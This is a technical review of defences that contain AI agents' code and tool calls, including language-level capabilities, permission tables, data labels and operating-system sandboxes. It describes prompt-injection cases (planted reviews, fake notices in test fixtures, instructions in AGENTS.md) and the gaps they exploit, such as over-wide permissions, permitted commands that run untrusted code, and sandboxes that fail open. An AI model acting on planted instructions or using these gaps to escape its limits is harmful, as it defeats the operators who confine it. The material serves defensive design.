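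Surprisingly, Claude completed more tasks with the wrapper than without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that the setup may be the cause, because in plain-text mode Claude often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task. The figures show that the wrapper did not hinder Claude on these tasks, but they are weak evidence that it helps.

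AgentDojo is a more independent test because other researchers wrote its tasks and attacks. Odersky and colleagues adapted all four of its domains to TACIT and ran them with two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high. Of 1,926 injection trials, the benchmark counted one as a successful attack. In that trial, the user had asked for a booking at one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the correct hotel but quoted the reviews, so the other hotel's name appeared in its answer and triggered the benchmark's check. Odersky and colleagues blame the scoring method. Their explanation seems fair, since their policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user.

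The loss in usefulness was larger on AgentDojo. The TACIT paper describes the system's task completion rate as comparable to that of CaMeL, which tracks data through its own Python interpreter. With Gemini, the two systems were within nine percentage points on the banking, workplace and Slack tasks. With o4-mini-high, however, TACIT completed 52.9% of the workplace tasks against CaMeL's 81.4%, and 47.6% of the Slack tasks against 68.6%. Much of the data in these domains is classified, so the agent had to work without seeing it.

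Other tests compared Scala programs with ordinary tool calls on tasks that had no attacks. On τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala over ten runs per task. Odersky and colleagues credit the typed results and the compiler's error messages. Part of the gain may come from writing code rather than from Scala itself, since the CodeAct experiments also found that code worked better than JSON. A comparison with Python programs could have separated the two effects.

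On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five bugs that could easily be chance. This is encouraging because coding agents normally rely heavily on a shell.

Models had little trouble with the language. On τ²-bench, between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs needed retries, and one or two were usually enough. Many of the errors were unrelated to security. For example, models often wrote a price such as `$50` inside a string where Scala treats the dollar sign as the start of a variable. The compiler checked a typical program in less than a second.

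### Where the guarantee ends

Odersky and colleagues leave timing channels out of scope. A pure function could take longer when a report contains a certain word, and anyone who can measure the delay learns one bit about the report. Repeated measurements could reveal more. This leakage may be acceptable for quarterly reports, but less so for a short, valuable secret such as an API key.

External commands are a bigger problem in practice. Scala's types don't constrain other programs that generated code starts, so the only remaining protection is the list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of specific safe commands and give `git diff` and `sbt`, a build tool for Scala, as examples. The choice of `sbt` is questionable because it runs code from the project's own build files. An agent that can edit those files could run code that bypasses the type checker. The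 later README's sample configuration also permits `java` and `make`, which have the same problem. For critical deployments, Odersky and colleagues recommend running TACIT inside a sandbox as well.

The agent must also have no other tools that reach the same resources. TACIT's README recommends turning off a coding agent's built-in tools for shell commands, files and web pages. If the shell stays on, the model can read a classified file without writing any Scala.

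`Classified` protects the secrecy of data but not its accuracy. By default, an agent can replace the contents of a classified file, because generated code may wrap any text and write it there. According to Glama, operators can disable such writes, and they should do so for files that only need to be read. TACIT's time limit is also incomplete. When a program exceeds it, the model gets an error, but a program that only computes may keep running in the background and using processor time. According to the README, the limit is not a sandbox boundary.

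All of these guarantees depend on trusted code. TACIT's reusable library has about 1,000 lines of Scala, which a careful team can review, but the trusted computing base also includes the compiler, the Java virtual machine and every library marked `@assumeSafe`. Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs for the core of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that showing that safe mode provides its intended guarantees would need a further argument.

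The compiler feature is also new. Safe mode was added as an experimental feature in Scala 3.8.3, and the notes for the next version, *github scala/scala3 3.8.4-RC1*, list further fixes to it. Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable". Odersky and colleagues call Scala 3 the only production-ready language with this kind of tracking. That may be true of the language as a whole, but the part that confines generated code is not yet production-ready.

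### Giving up the host language

With TACIT, a model can write only Scala that uses the safe part of the standard library and whatever the developers have wrapped. Odersky and colleagues wrote a few hundred lines of Scala for each airline or retail domain in their tests, describing the available functions and data. They consider this about as long as the JSON descriptions it replaces, and models can help write it. Wrapping a large scientific library would be much more work, because someone would have to decide which functions are safe and which capabilities each one needs.

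The run-time environments take similar effort to adopt, though less for a team that already works in JavaScript. A team that already uses Cloudflare could probably adopt isolates quickly for small programs, and WebAssembly may suit a team that wants to keep Python and needs few compiled packages. The case for TACIT is strongest when an agent has to process private data that its model must not see, because Hardened JavaScript, WebAssembly and isolates do not provide that protection by themselves.

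The report reader could use any of them today, since searching four text files requires little more than string functions. If its users began asking for forecasts and charts, the model would probably default to Python with packages such as pandas and Matplotlib. The developers would then have to either provide each forecasting and charting operation as a trusted function or let the model write ordinary Python and contain it some other way.

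## Can the runtime check permissions on the agent's behalf?

A team that wants to keep its host language and usual tools can have the runtime check permissions. The runtime keeps a table of what the agent may do and carries out only the tool calls that match it. Several recent systems work this way, and in some of them the table's entries are called capabilities, although the model holds no reference to any resource and sends only a tool name and some strings.

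Such a table can limit structured tool calls precisely, with rights that vary by agent and by stage of a task. It is much weaker when a permitted call starts a program, because the runtime checks the call but not what the program does afterwards.

### Permissions as effects and predicates

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a permission layer for coding agents. Each permission is a pair, Cap[*e*, *φ*], where *e* is an effect (reading, writing or executing) and *φ* is a predicate on the arguments of a call. A permission covers a call if the tool has the effect *e* and *φ* is true of the call's arguments.

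For files, the predicate tests whether a path lies inside a directory. Suppose the developers of the report reader stopped running generated code and gave the model a general `read` tool, with this permission:

```
Cap[Read, within(canon(path), "/srv/reports")]
```

The function `canon` works out which file a path really leads to, by resolving `..` and symbolic links (entries in a directory that point to another file). The runtime would treat four calls as follows:

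| Call | Path after `canon` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `read("/srv/reports/q1.txt")` | `/srv/reports/q1.txt` | allowed |
| `read("/srv/reports/../secrets/api.key")` | `/srv/secrets/api.key` | refused, outside the directory |
| `read("/srv/reports-old/q1.txt")` | `/srv/reports-old/q1.txt` | refused, outside the directory |
| `write("/srv/reports/q1.txt", "...")` | `/srv/reports/q1.txt` | refused, wrong effect |

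A check that only compared the first characters of the path with `/srv/reports` would have let the second and third calls through.

The predicate splits a shell command into its parts and compares each with a list of permitted programs and arguments. Permission to run `pytest`, a Python test program, therefore doesn't cover a second command that the model joins to it with `&&`.

### The three rules of CapScope

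Bouras and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a login module's failing tests. An orchestrator agent has a runner agent run the tests and a patcher agent edit the source code. An attacker has planted a fixture (supporting code for the tests) that prints a fake notice that a signing key has changed. The notice includes a request to put the new value, which the attacker chose, into `src/auth/keys.py`. A list of forbidden paths and commands would probably not include that file, because it is an ordinary source file.

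CapScope controls permissions with three rules:

1. **Mint.** New permissions come only from trusted input. Before any agent reads a file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and proposes the permissions that the task will need. Ordinary code validates the proposal and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task. Here the ceiling covers reading the project, writing to `src/`, and running `pytest` and a type checker. Only the user can add to it later.
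2. **Derive.** When an agent delegates a subtask, it requests permissions for the new agent. The runtime keeps those that fit within the ceiling and drops the rest. A permission with predicate *φ′* fits within one with predicate *φ* if they have the same effect and *φ* is true whenever *φ′* is. The runner gets permission to read `tests/` and run `pytest`, and nothing else.
3. **Invoke.** Before each tool call, the runtime looks for a permission that covers it in the table of the agent that made the call. If there is none, the call fails and the model receives a refusal.

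When the runner reads the fake notice and tries to write the key, the call fails because the runner is not allowed to write to any file. A single policy for the whole task would have allowed the write, since the patcher needs to write to `src/`.

The second rule is a form of attenuation, but it works on entries in a table. Bouras and colleagues call CapScope "a host-side reference monitor rather than an object-capability system", because the model still names resources with strings. Trusted code therefore has to interpret every path and command correctly. But CapScope needs no new language, and Bouras and colleagues added it to Pi, an open-source coding agent, without changing Pi's own code. A runtime only has to let CapScope block a call before it happens and keep separate state for each agent.

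### What the 300 runs found

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test. They planted the same instruction in five places: a README, an `AGENTS.md` file, a skill file (reusable instructions for agents), a source code comment, and the test output. The instruction was to run a project utility or write to a project file, which might be legitimate in another task but had nothing to do with the repair. Every run used the model qwen3.5-flash and the same division of work, with a verifier that reran the tests at the end.

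| Permissions | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for every agent | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because the injected actions looked like normal project work. The shared policy is the most informative comparison because it also came from trusted input before any agent had read the planted text, and it led to the same number of repairs. So separate permissions for each agent probably account for most of the drop from 33 to 3.

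CapScope did not make the model harder to mislead. In 34 of its 75 runs, an agent still tried to carry out the injected action, and in 27 of those it tried more than once. These repeated attempts help explain the longer run times.

All three successful attacks came from `AGENTS.md`. Bouras and colleagues give two explanations for attacks that get through. A permission may be wider than the subtask requires, such as access to a whole directory when the agent needs one file. Or the planted text may influence how the orchestrator words a subtask, so that the new agent receives the permission the attacker wanted. In both cases the action is within the task's ceiling, so the runtime finds a valid permission and allows the call. Bouras and colleagues don't say which explanation applies to which of the three runs.

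Seven repair attempts failed under CapScope. In two of them, the initial model call had left out the permission to edit the source code, so the patcher could not make the fix. In another two, the runner proposed the right edit but it was never passed to the patcher. The last three had passing tests but ran out of time. Missing permissions would probably be a bigger problem in larger tasks, because it is harder to predict from file names alone what a large refactoring will touch. The experiment covered only five small repairs and one model, so it is good evidence for the ranking of the four designs but not for exact rates.

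### Permissions that expire

An agent may need a file for one step but keep access to it for the rest of the task. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, proposes a permission layer called PORTICO that withdraws access when the reason for it ends. It relies on a written contract for each task, which lists the permissions the agent starts with, others it may request, and the events that end them.

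In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and pass it on to `src/serialization.py`:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the test command.
2. It tries to read some notes about packaging. The contract forbids this, so the call fails.
3. It requests access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract allows this, and PORTICO issues a handle, an opaque identifier that works only for this file, effect and stage of the task.
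4. The agent reads and edits the file through handles of this kind.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and stops offering them to the model.
6. The agent tries to use an old handle again, and the call fails.

Only trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO started, can end or renew a permission. If the model writes that it has finished a step, the permission does not change. A handle resembles Miller's revocable forwarder, but it is an entry in the runtime's table and limits only tools that go through PORTICO.

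Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. Afterwards PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, and the other version allowed all ten. This result follows almost directly from the design, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how many real attacks it would stop.

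The drawbacks are more informative. On a larger set of coding tasks, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permitted tools. In a supplementary test on real Python projects, it completed 31 of 42 task-model combinations, while the version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes this gap to contracts that ended access too early or gave no trusted way to restore it, and to models that did not ask again. Someone also has to write the contracts, and the study did not measure how long that takes.

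### Permissions for agents that change or move

Some agents run for a long time and extend themselves by loading new instructions, writing their own tools or starting child agents. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for such agents. Its main principle is that a new tool may change what an agent can request but not what it is authorised to do. The runtime runs its checks in the function that accesses the resource, so they apply to every tool that uses that function. An action needs a matching permission and must fit within the remaining budget and any ceiling set for the task. Some actions also need a person's approval, which can create a permission that works once, for that exact action.

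Agent libOS also checks permissions when it starts a new agent from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of an agent's state. Copying the old permission table would restore any permissions revoked since the checkpoint was saved, so Agent libOS compares the saved permissions with the current ones and drops those that are no longer valid. In the main test suite, Zhang reports 0 of 119 unauthorised effects and 0 of 119 mistaken refusals.

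*WebAgents* (Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to agents that people download from the web. A package contains a workflow and a list of what it needs, such as a literature search or a model that can return structured data. Listing a requirement does not grant it, because the user decides which tools, models and personal data the workflow may use. The runtime records these decisions in a Run Plan, along with a hash of the package, a short value that changes if the contents do. Just before execution, the runtime checks everything against the plan again and does not start the workflow if anything differs.

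Fenoglio and colleagues tested the runtime with 716 violations, such as altered packages, expired consent and calls to unapproved tools. The runtime refused every one before the forbidden step and accepted all 295 legitimate cases run for comparison. They then switched off parts of the system one at a time. Without the final comparison with the plan, the runtime caught only 30.9% of the 55 violations that involved a changed plan, so that check is necessary. However, the same team wrote the rules and the violations, and the tests used simulated models and services. The perfect score therefore shows that the runtime follows its specification, but not how it would fare against an attack the team had not thought of.

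### CaMeL's labels on data

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the word "capability" for a label on data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the label records a value's sources and permitted readers. CaMeL runs the agent's plan in its own interpreter, which attaches these labels to values and makes the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from documents when the plan requires it.

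*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines the label formally as a pair from Sources × Readers and combines labels one component at a time. When a program joins two values, the result has the sources of both, and only those who may read both values may read it. Suppose a user of the report reader asks for a summary by email:

```
                        sources           readers
user's note             {user}            anyone
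text of q1.txt          {q1.txt}          {user, accountant}
note and text joined    {user, q1.txt}    {user, accountant}
```

Before each tool call, a policy function receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for email could require that the address come only from the user and that the recipient be permitted to read the message. If a planted sentence in `q1.txt` supplied the address, the address's label would list `q1.txt` as a source, and the policy would deny the call. CapScope cannot make this distinction because its predicates receive the address but not its source. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope does not protect confidentiality, since an agent can read a permitted file and then write its contents to another permitted place.

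These labels are almost the opposite of capabilities in Miller's sense, because they restrict what anyone can do with a value and grant no access.

CaMeL can follow data between tool calls because its interpreter runs every step of the program. This reveals more about generated code than a permission table can. However, Odersky and colleagues, who built the competing system TACIT, point out that agents can use only a subset of Python, without recursion or custom functions. They add that a value loses its label once it enters a model's conversation. The policies can also be too strict for ordinary work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a default that rejects every tool call whose arguments depend on untrusted data, and reports a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo. It suggests a basic check for harmless read-only actions, and full checks plus additional approval for irreversible ones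 such as payments.

### Missing and late checks

Permission tables help only if every sensitive action goes through a correct check at the right time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, audited the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer with access to the shell, files and stored passwords. They analysed 446 security advisories from the first months of 2026 for which they could recover the faulty code. These are some of the weaknesses that involve access checks:

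| Weakness | Advisories | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization bypass | 77 | a check exists, but a caller can avoid it |
| Path traversal | 31 | a path leads outside the permitted directory |
| Missing authorization | 18 | there is no check |
| Incomplete denylist | 16 | the list of forbidden items has a gap |
| Symlink following | 15 | a link inside the permitted directory leads out of it |
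| Gap between check and use | 10 | the resource changes after the check has approved it |

Zhang and colleagues also describe checks that run in the wrong order, though they don't count these cases separately. A runtime might ask for permission after it has already performed the action, or run a downloaded skill's setup code before checking whether the skill is allowed. A reviewer could easily miss such a fault because the code does contain the check. Every part of the runtime has the user's full rights, so one missing or late check can expose the whole account.

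Standard tools find few of these faults. The existing rules of the code scanners Semgrep and CodeQL detected 21.7% and 13.8% of the 217 advisories that the team had set aside for testing. With new rules for agent runtimes, the scanners detected 66.8% and 75.1%. The scoring was generous, since a warning anywhere in a file that the developers later fixed counted as a detection. When Zhang and colleagues ran the rules on the current version of OpenClaw and reviewed 50 warnings, only six matched the weakness the rule described.

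The audit covers only one program, and the number of advisories partly reflects how many people were looking for faults in it. It is still a useful warning for a small team that plans to write its own checks. A list of forbidden items is especially hard to audit because a scanner can't detect a missing item without a reference for what the list should contain.

### What a check on a program cannot see

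Even a complete and correct set of checks on tool calls can't cover what a program does once it is running, which is a serious limit for generated code. In CapScope's example, the runner is allowed to run `pytest`. When the runtime receives a call to execute `pytest tests/test_auth.py`, it finds a permission that covers the call and starts the program. `pytest` then imports and runs the project's own Python files. Their code can open files and connections without a tool call, so the runtime has nothing to check.

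The attacker in the example used a test fixture to print a fake notice and hoped an agent would act on it. But a fixture is code, so it could have changed `src/auth/keys.py` directly while the tests ran, even though the runner had no permission to write. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that a permitted command can run untrusted project code, and say a process sandbox is still necessary. Their result of 3 in 75 does not cover this risk, because the injections in their experiment were instructions that worked only if an agent followed them.

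The same gap exists when no attacker has touched the tests. The patcher is allowed to write to `src/`, and the runner is allowed to run tests that import files from `src/`. Each permission is narrow, but together they let the model write a program and have it executed. In Miller's terms, the agents' authority far exceeds their permissions, and can include everything a process can do under the account that runs the tests.

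CapScope lets an agent with permission to run commands use `grep`, `find` and `ls` on paths it has no permission to read. In the report reader, `grep` could therefore print the API key even though the `read` tool would refuse to open the file.

The other systems have the same limit or avoid it by restricting what can run:

- PORTICO works out the effects of a shell command where it can, and refuses a command that it cannot classify or asks for approval. Santos-Grueiro excludes any file, network or shell access that bypasses these checks from the system's guarantees.
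- Agent libOS replaces the command line of Git, a version control program, with a fixed set of operations, because Git's options and configuration files can start other programs. But if an agent also has permission to run an interpreter, its code can call Git directly with the user's rights, as Zhang points out.
- WebAgents allows no Python code or shell scripts in its packages, only workflows made from six types of step. Fenoglio and colleagues say that packages with executable code would need another isolation boundary.

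The original report reader effectively has one tool call, "run this Python program". A permission table could allow or refuse that call, but for finer control its predicate would have to inspect the program's text, which has the same weaknesses as the syntax filters for Python. Code that runs through `exec()` might also be able to change the table.

If the developers gave up generated code and offered the model only `read_report`, a table with a single read permission would be enough to keep the model away from the key file. To keep generated code, they have to restrict the process that runs it.

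## Which operating-system boundaries contain arbitrary code?

Code that can use the whole host language has to be limited from outside its process. Whichever Python function the code calls, it still needs a system call to access a file, use the network or run another program, and the kernel can block that call.

The available boundaries differ mainly in how much the code shares with its host. Operating-system sandboxes and containers run the code on the host's kernel, gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host's kernel, and a virtual machine has its own kernel. WebAssembly and isolates also confine code from outside, but many Python packages do not run in them.

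### A child process keeps the same rights

The developers of the report reader could replace `exec()` with a new interpreter for each program:

```python
import subprocess, sys

def run(generated_code):
    result = subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-c", generated_code],
                            capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=10)
    return result.stdout
```

Generated code that runs in a child process has its own memory, so it can't change the runtime's objects, and if it crashes, the runtime keeps going. But the program that prints the key still works, because the child process runs under the same account as the runtime.

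Developers can start the child process with an empty environment so that it doesn't inherit the database password, but Linux normally lets a process read the starting environment of other processes under the same account. Depending on the system's settings, the child may also be able to attach to the runtime as a debugger and read its memory.

A child process that the runtime forks is worse, because it starts with a copy of the parent's memory, which would include the logged-in client for the model provider and the key. Python's `multiprocessing` module forked by default on Linux until version 3.14, so a developer could easily fork one by accident.

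According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, starts users' hooks (commands that run at set points in a session) and local tool servers as separate processes that run unconstrained on the host. *EffGen* offers a subprocess, Docker and Firecracker as backends for its code executor, but a subprocess contains very little unless the framework adds other restrictions.

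Running the child under a second user account is a simple improvement. If that account can read `/srv/reports` but not `/srv/secrets`, the kernel blocks the child from opening the key file. It also usually stops the child from inspecting the runtime's processes. The child can still use the network and read any file that all accounts may read. The runtime needs special privileges to start a process under another account.

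### Linux sandboxes

bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that starts a program in its own namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes a separate view of something the kernel manages, such as the filesystem or the list of running processes. bubblewrap begins with an empty filesystem and adds only what the command line names. The report reader could start each program like this:

```
bwrap \
    --ro-bind /usr /usr \
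    --symlink usr/lib /lib \
    --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
    --proc /proc --dev /dev \
    --ro-bind /srv/reports /srv/reports \
    --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
    --new-session --clearenv \
    /usr/bin/python3 -
```

The interpreter reads the generated program from its standard input. It can use the host's installed software in `/usr` and read the reports, but `/srv/secrets` does not exist in its filesystem. `--unshare-pid` hides the host's other processes, `--unshare-net` leaves only a loopback network, and `--clearenv` removes the environment variables. The program no longer needs `read_report` because it can safely call `open` itself.

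Most of this protection is optional, since bubblewrap creates only a new filesystem namespace by default, according to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* manual page. Without `--unshare-net`, the program would have the runtime's full network access. The maintainers describe bubblewrap as a toolkit rather than a finished sandbox with its own policy, and warn that anything mounted inside could be used to gain more privileges. For example, the program may be able to use a mounted socket to reach a system service that runs commands outside the sandbox.

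Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process give up some of its own access. In *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), its author gives the goal as restricting "ambient rights", such as access to the whole filesystem. A process first lists the kinds of access it wants the kernel to control, which the kernel will then deny unless a rule allows them. A simplified policy for the report reader would be:

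```
control:  reading, writing and executing files; TCP; UDP
allow:    read and execute    /usr
allow:    read                /srv/reports
```

The process then applies the policy to itself. It can add restrictions later but cannot remove any, and every child process inherits them. No rule covers `/srv/secrets` or any network port, so the kernel denies access to both. Landlock also prevents a restricted process from debugging one that has more access, which protects the runtime's memory.

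The developers would have to apply this policy in a child process. By default, it covers only the thread that requests it and that thread's later children, and the restricted thread would still share memory with unrestricted threads in the same process. Applying the policy to the whole runtime would block the runtime's own access to its key file and the network.

Landlock's network rules filter by port, not by host, so they cannot allow one server and refuse another on the same port. Older kernels support fewer restrictions. TCP rules arrived in version 4 of Landlock's interface and UDP rules in version 10. Salaün recommends that applications use whatever the kernel supports, which is sensible for a program that needs some protection from its own bugs. A runtime that depends on a closed network should instead refuse to start if the kernel lacks the network rules it needs, because with version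 3 the policy above would restrict files but leave the network open.

seccomp filters system calls by their number and arguments. A filter cannot follow pointers, and a program passes a file's name to the kernel as a pointer. The filter therefore can't distinguish a request for a report from a request for the key file. It can block whole kinds of call, such as those that create network sockets or attach a debugger. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF* page states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and presents it as a way to expose less of the kernel. bubblewrap can load a seccomp filter, so the two often work together.

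All three mechanisms usually take less time to set up than Python takes to start, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* calls the overhead minimal, apart from some slightly slower file operations. They don't limit processor time or memory, so developers also need the kernel's control groups or similar limits to stop a program from exhausting the machine.

### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the sandbox framework built into macOS. The kernel checks a process's operations against a profile that lists what the process may do, and child processes inherit the profile. Sandboxed code shares the kernel and the real filesystem with the host, as it does under Landlock.

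Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and the same settings give slightly different protection on each. The runtime denies writes to certain sensitive files, such as Git hooks, which Git runs automatically. On macOS, the system checks each write as it happens, so the rule also covers a repository that the agent creates after launch. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files at launch, so it does not protect files created afterwards.

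According to Anthropic, some command-line programs written in Go fail to verify secure connections under Seatbelt, and `docker` does not work inside the sandbox on either system. On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.

### Containers and gVisor

A container combines namespaces, limits on memory and processor time, and a packaged filesystem called an image. The host's kernel performs the checks, as it does for bubblewrap. Developers have to build and update the image, but it gives them the same Python version and packages on every machine. A container typically takes longer to start than a process in bubblewrap, but starts quickly enough to use a new one for each task or conversation.

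The main weakness of both containers and bubblewrap is that every system call goes to the host's kernel. A flaw in how the kernel handles a call could give the code control of the host. Salaün adds that namespaces were "not designed for access-control" and that their complexity can cause security problems, especially when untrusted processes can manipulate them. Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict the namespaces that ordinary users may create, so bubblewrap does not work there until an administrator makes an exception.

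gVisor, which Google developed, reduces this exposure. It is a program that implements much of Linux's system call interface itself. When generated code in a gVisor container opens a file, gVisor receives the call and handles it, using only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker would usually need to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in what it can still reach.

The extra layer makes system calls slower. A program that reads thousands of small files would slow down far more than one that mostly does arithmetic. Software that depends on unusual kernel features may not run. Neither problem matters much for the report reader, which has four text files.

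### Virtual machines and remote sandboxes

A virtual machine (VM) runs a complete operating system, called the guest, with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor uses processor features to separate the guest from the host. If generated code exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel, it gains control of the guest but still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the host. The VM shares with the host only the physical hardware and any folders, devices and network connections the host gives it.

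A full VM may take several seconds or more to start and needs memory for a second operating system. A microVM leaves out most of the emulated hardware, and Amazon advertises start-up times as low as 125 milliseconds for its microVM system, Firecracker. Docker offers microVMs for coding agents, but its claim that they leave "no path back to the host" is too strong, because hypervisors occasionally have flaws and the code can change any host folder that the user shares with write access.

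With a remote sandbox, such as Modal's, the report reader's key file and memory are on a different machine from the generated code. The developers have to upload the reports, accept network delays and trust the provider with the data. "Remote" describes only where the code runs. If the provider runs several customers' code on one machine, the provider still needs a container, gVisor or a VM to isolate each customer's code.

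All of these boundaries cut the code off from live objects in the runtime, such as `read_report` or a logged-in database client. Variables also disappear between programs, unless the runtime keeps one sandboxed interpreter open for the whole conversation. Keeping it open spreads the start-up time over many programs, so even a VM that starts slowly may be practical. The runtime should still create a new sandbox for each user, because an earlier user's program may have left data or altered files behind.

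### What the report reader's code could reach

The table assumes that the runtime shares only the reports, and shows what else the developers have to get right.

| Where the code runs | Key file | Database password | Network | Runtime's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `exec()` in the runtime | readable | readable | open | shared |
| Child process, same account | readable | readable | open | separate, but sometimes open to inspection |
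| Child process, second account | refused if file permissions exclude the account | protected if the runtime clears the environment | open | protected |
| bubblewrap | absent unless mounted | protected with a cleared environment and hidden processes | open unless the code gets its own network namespace | protected if other processes are hidden |
| Landlock | refused unless a rule allows it | protected if the runtime clears the environment | limited to permitted ports on recent kernels | protected |
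| seccomp alone | readable if other files are | readable | can be blocked completely | can block debugging |
| Seatbelt | depends on the profile | depends on the environment and profile | depends on the profile | depends on the profile |
| Docker container | absent unless mounted | absent unless passed in | open by default, but easy to turn off | protected |
| gVisor container | as for Docker | as for Docker | as for Docker | protected, with less of the host's kernel exposed |
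| Virtual machine | absent unless shared | absent unless passed in | depends on its virtual network | protected by a separate kernel |
| Remote sandbox | absent unless uploaded | absent unless sent | depends on the provider's settings | on another machine |

The network column covers only connections that the code opens itself. Printed output still reaches the model provider, so the developers have to block access to the key file as well as the network.

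Bubblewrap with the settings above seems sufficient for a single company's report reader. If strangers could submit tasks, or several customers shared the machine, gVisor or a VM would be worth the extra overhead, because a flaw in the shared kernel could expose everyone's data.

### Permission flags in Deno and Node.js

Some language runtimes have their own permission flags, which look like a cheaper alternative. Deno, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript, denies access to files, the network, environment variables and child processes unless the user allows it. This command would let a program read the reports and do little else:

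```
deno run --allow-read=/srv/reports program.ts
```

Deno's compiled code checks permissions before it makes a system call, and generated JavaScript has no ordinary way to change that check. This is much stronger than removing names from Python's built-ins. However, the permissions apply to all code on the same thread, so an agent runtime written for Deno would have to start generated code separately to give it fewer permissions than the runtime has. If the permission flags allow the code to start other programs, those programs do not inherit Deno's restrictions.

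Deno's maintainers present its permissions as protection against untrusted code, but their security documentation recommends more than one layer of defense for such code and suggests adding an operating-system sandbox or a VM. Without that extra layer, a flaw in Deno or its JavaScript engine could give the code access to everything that the process's account can reach.

Node.js has similar flags, called the Permission Model, but its maintainers promise less. They compare the feature to a seat belt that keeps trusted code from using files or other resources by accident. According to the documentation, it gives no security guarantees against malicious code, which may bypass it. The flags would suit a program that the developers wrote themselves, or serve as an extra layer inside a container. They should not be the only boundary around generated code that an attacker may have influenced.

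Standard Python has no comparable flags, so a team that wants to keep Python needs one of the operating-system boundaries anyway.

### Approval prompts and Anthropic's three products

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code could read files freely but relied on users to approve file writes, shell commands and network access. Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of the approval prompts, and that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. People paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

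Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 93% figure does not by itself show that users were careless. A better measure would be how often users approve harmful requests, which Anthropic does not report. In its data, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They had apparently moved from checking each step to watching for problems, which works only if they notice a problem before it does damage.

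Anthropic then added the Seatbelt and bubblewrap sandbox, and the number of permission prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal usage, according to *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Other users may see a different reduction, and the figure measures interruptions rather than prevented attacks. The safety argument is that the kernel enforces the boundary on every command, however tired the user is, and that users can give the remaining prompts more attention.

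Anthropic's products have different boundaries because their users and tasks differ:

- The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Each session has a temporary filesystem and no access to the user's own files, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its infrastructure and keep customers apart.
- Claude Code needs a developer's files, shell and tools. It has a local sandbox, which starts quickly, and asks the user about exceptions. Anthropic considers this reasonable because most of its users can read shell commands.
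- Claude Cowork does general office work on a user's computer. Many of its users cannot judge a shell command, so Anthropic chose a VM that sees only the folders the user selects and does not depend on their approval.

Anthropic originally ran Cowork's whole agent inside the VM, and no process outside had the authority to let a command out. In Claude Code, by contrast, a persuasive prompt or a careless click can let a command out of the sandbox. But Cowork was unusable whenever its VM failed to start, and the agent could not help fix the problem. So Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the VM and kept code execution inside. It considers the effect on security minimal because the VM still limits the generated code. The report's reader needs the same division between its runtime and its programs.

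The VM also prevents the software that companies use to detect attacks on their computers from monitoring activity inside it, so Cowork appears as a single opaque process. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

### Gaps that remain

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not its built-in file tools, hooks or local tool servers. Users have to turn the sandbox on, and its default settings let commands read most of the computer, including files that contain credentials. In the report reader, these defaults would block the network but let the program print the key. Anthropic recommends running the whole agent inside a container, a VM or Anthropic's sandbox runtime when nobody is supervising it.

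Sandboxes can also fail open. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing. An administrator can make it refuse to start instead, and can stop the agent from retrying blocked commands outside the sandbox. Adding a container configuration to a team's code repository leaves a similar gap. Anthropic calls this a convention because developers can still start the agent outside the container.

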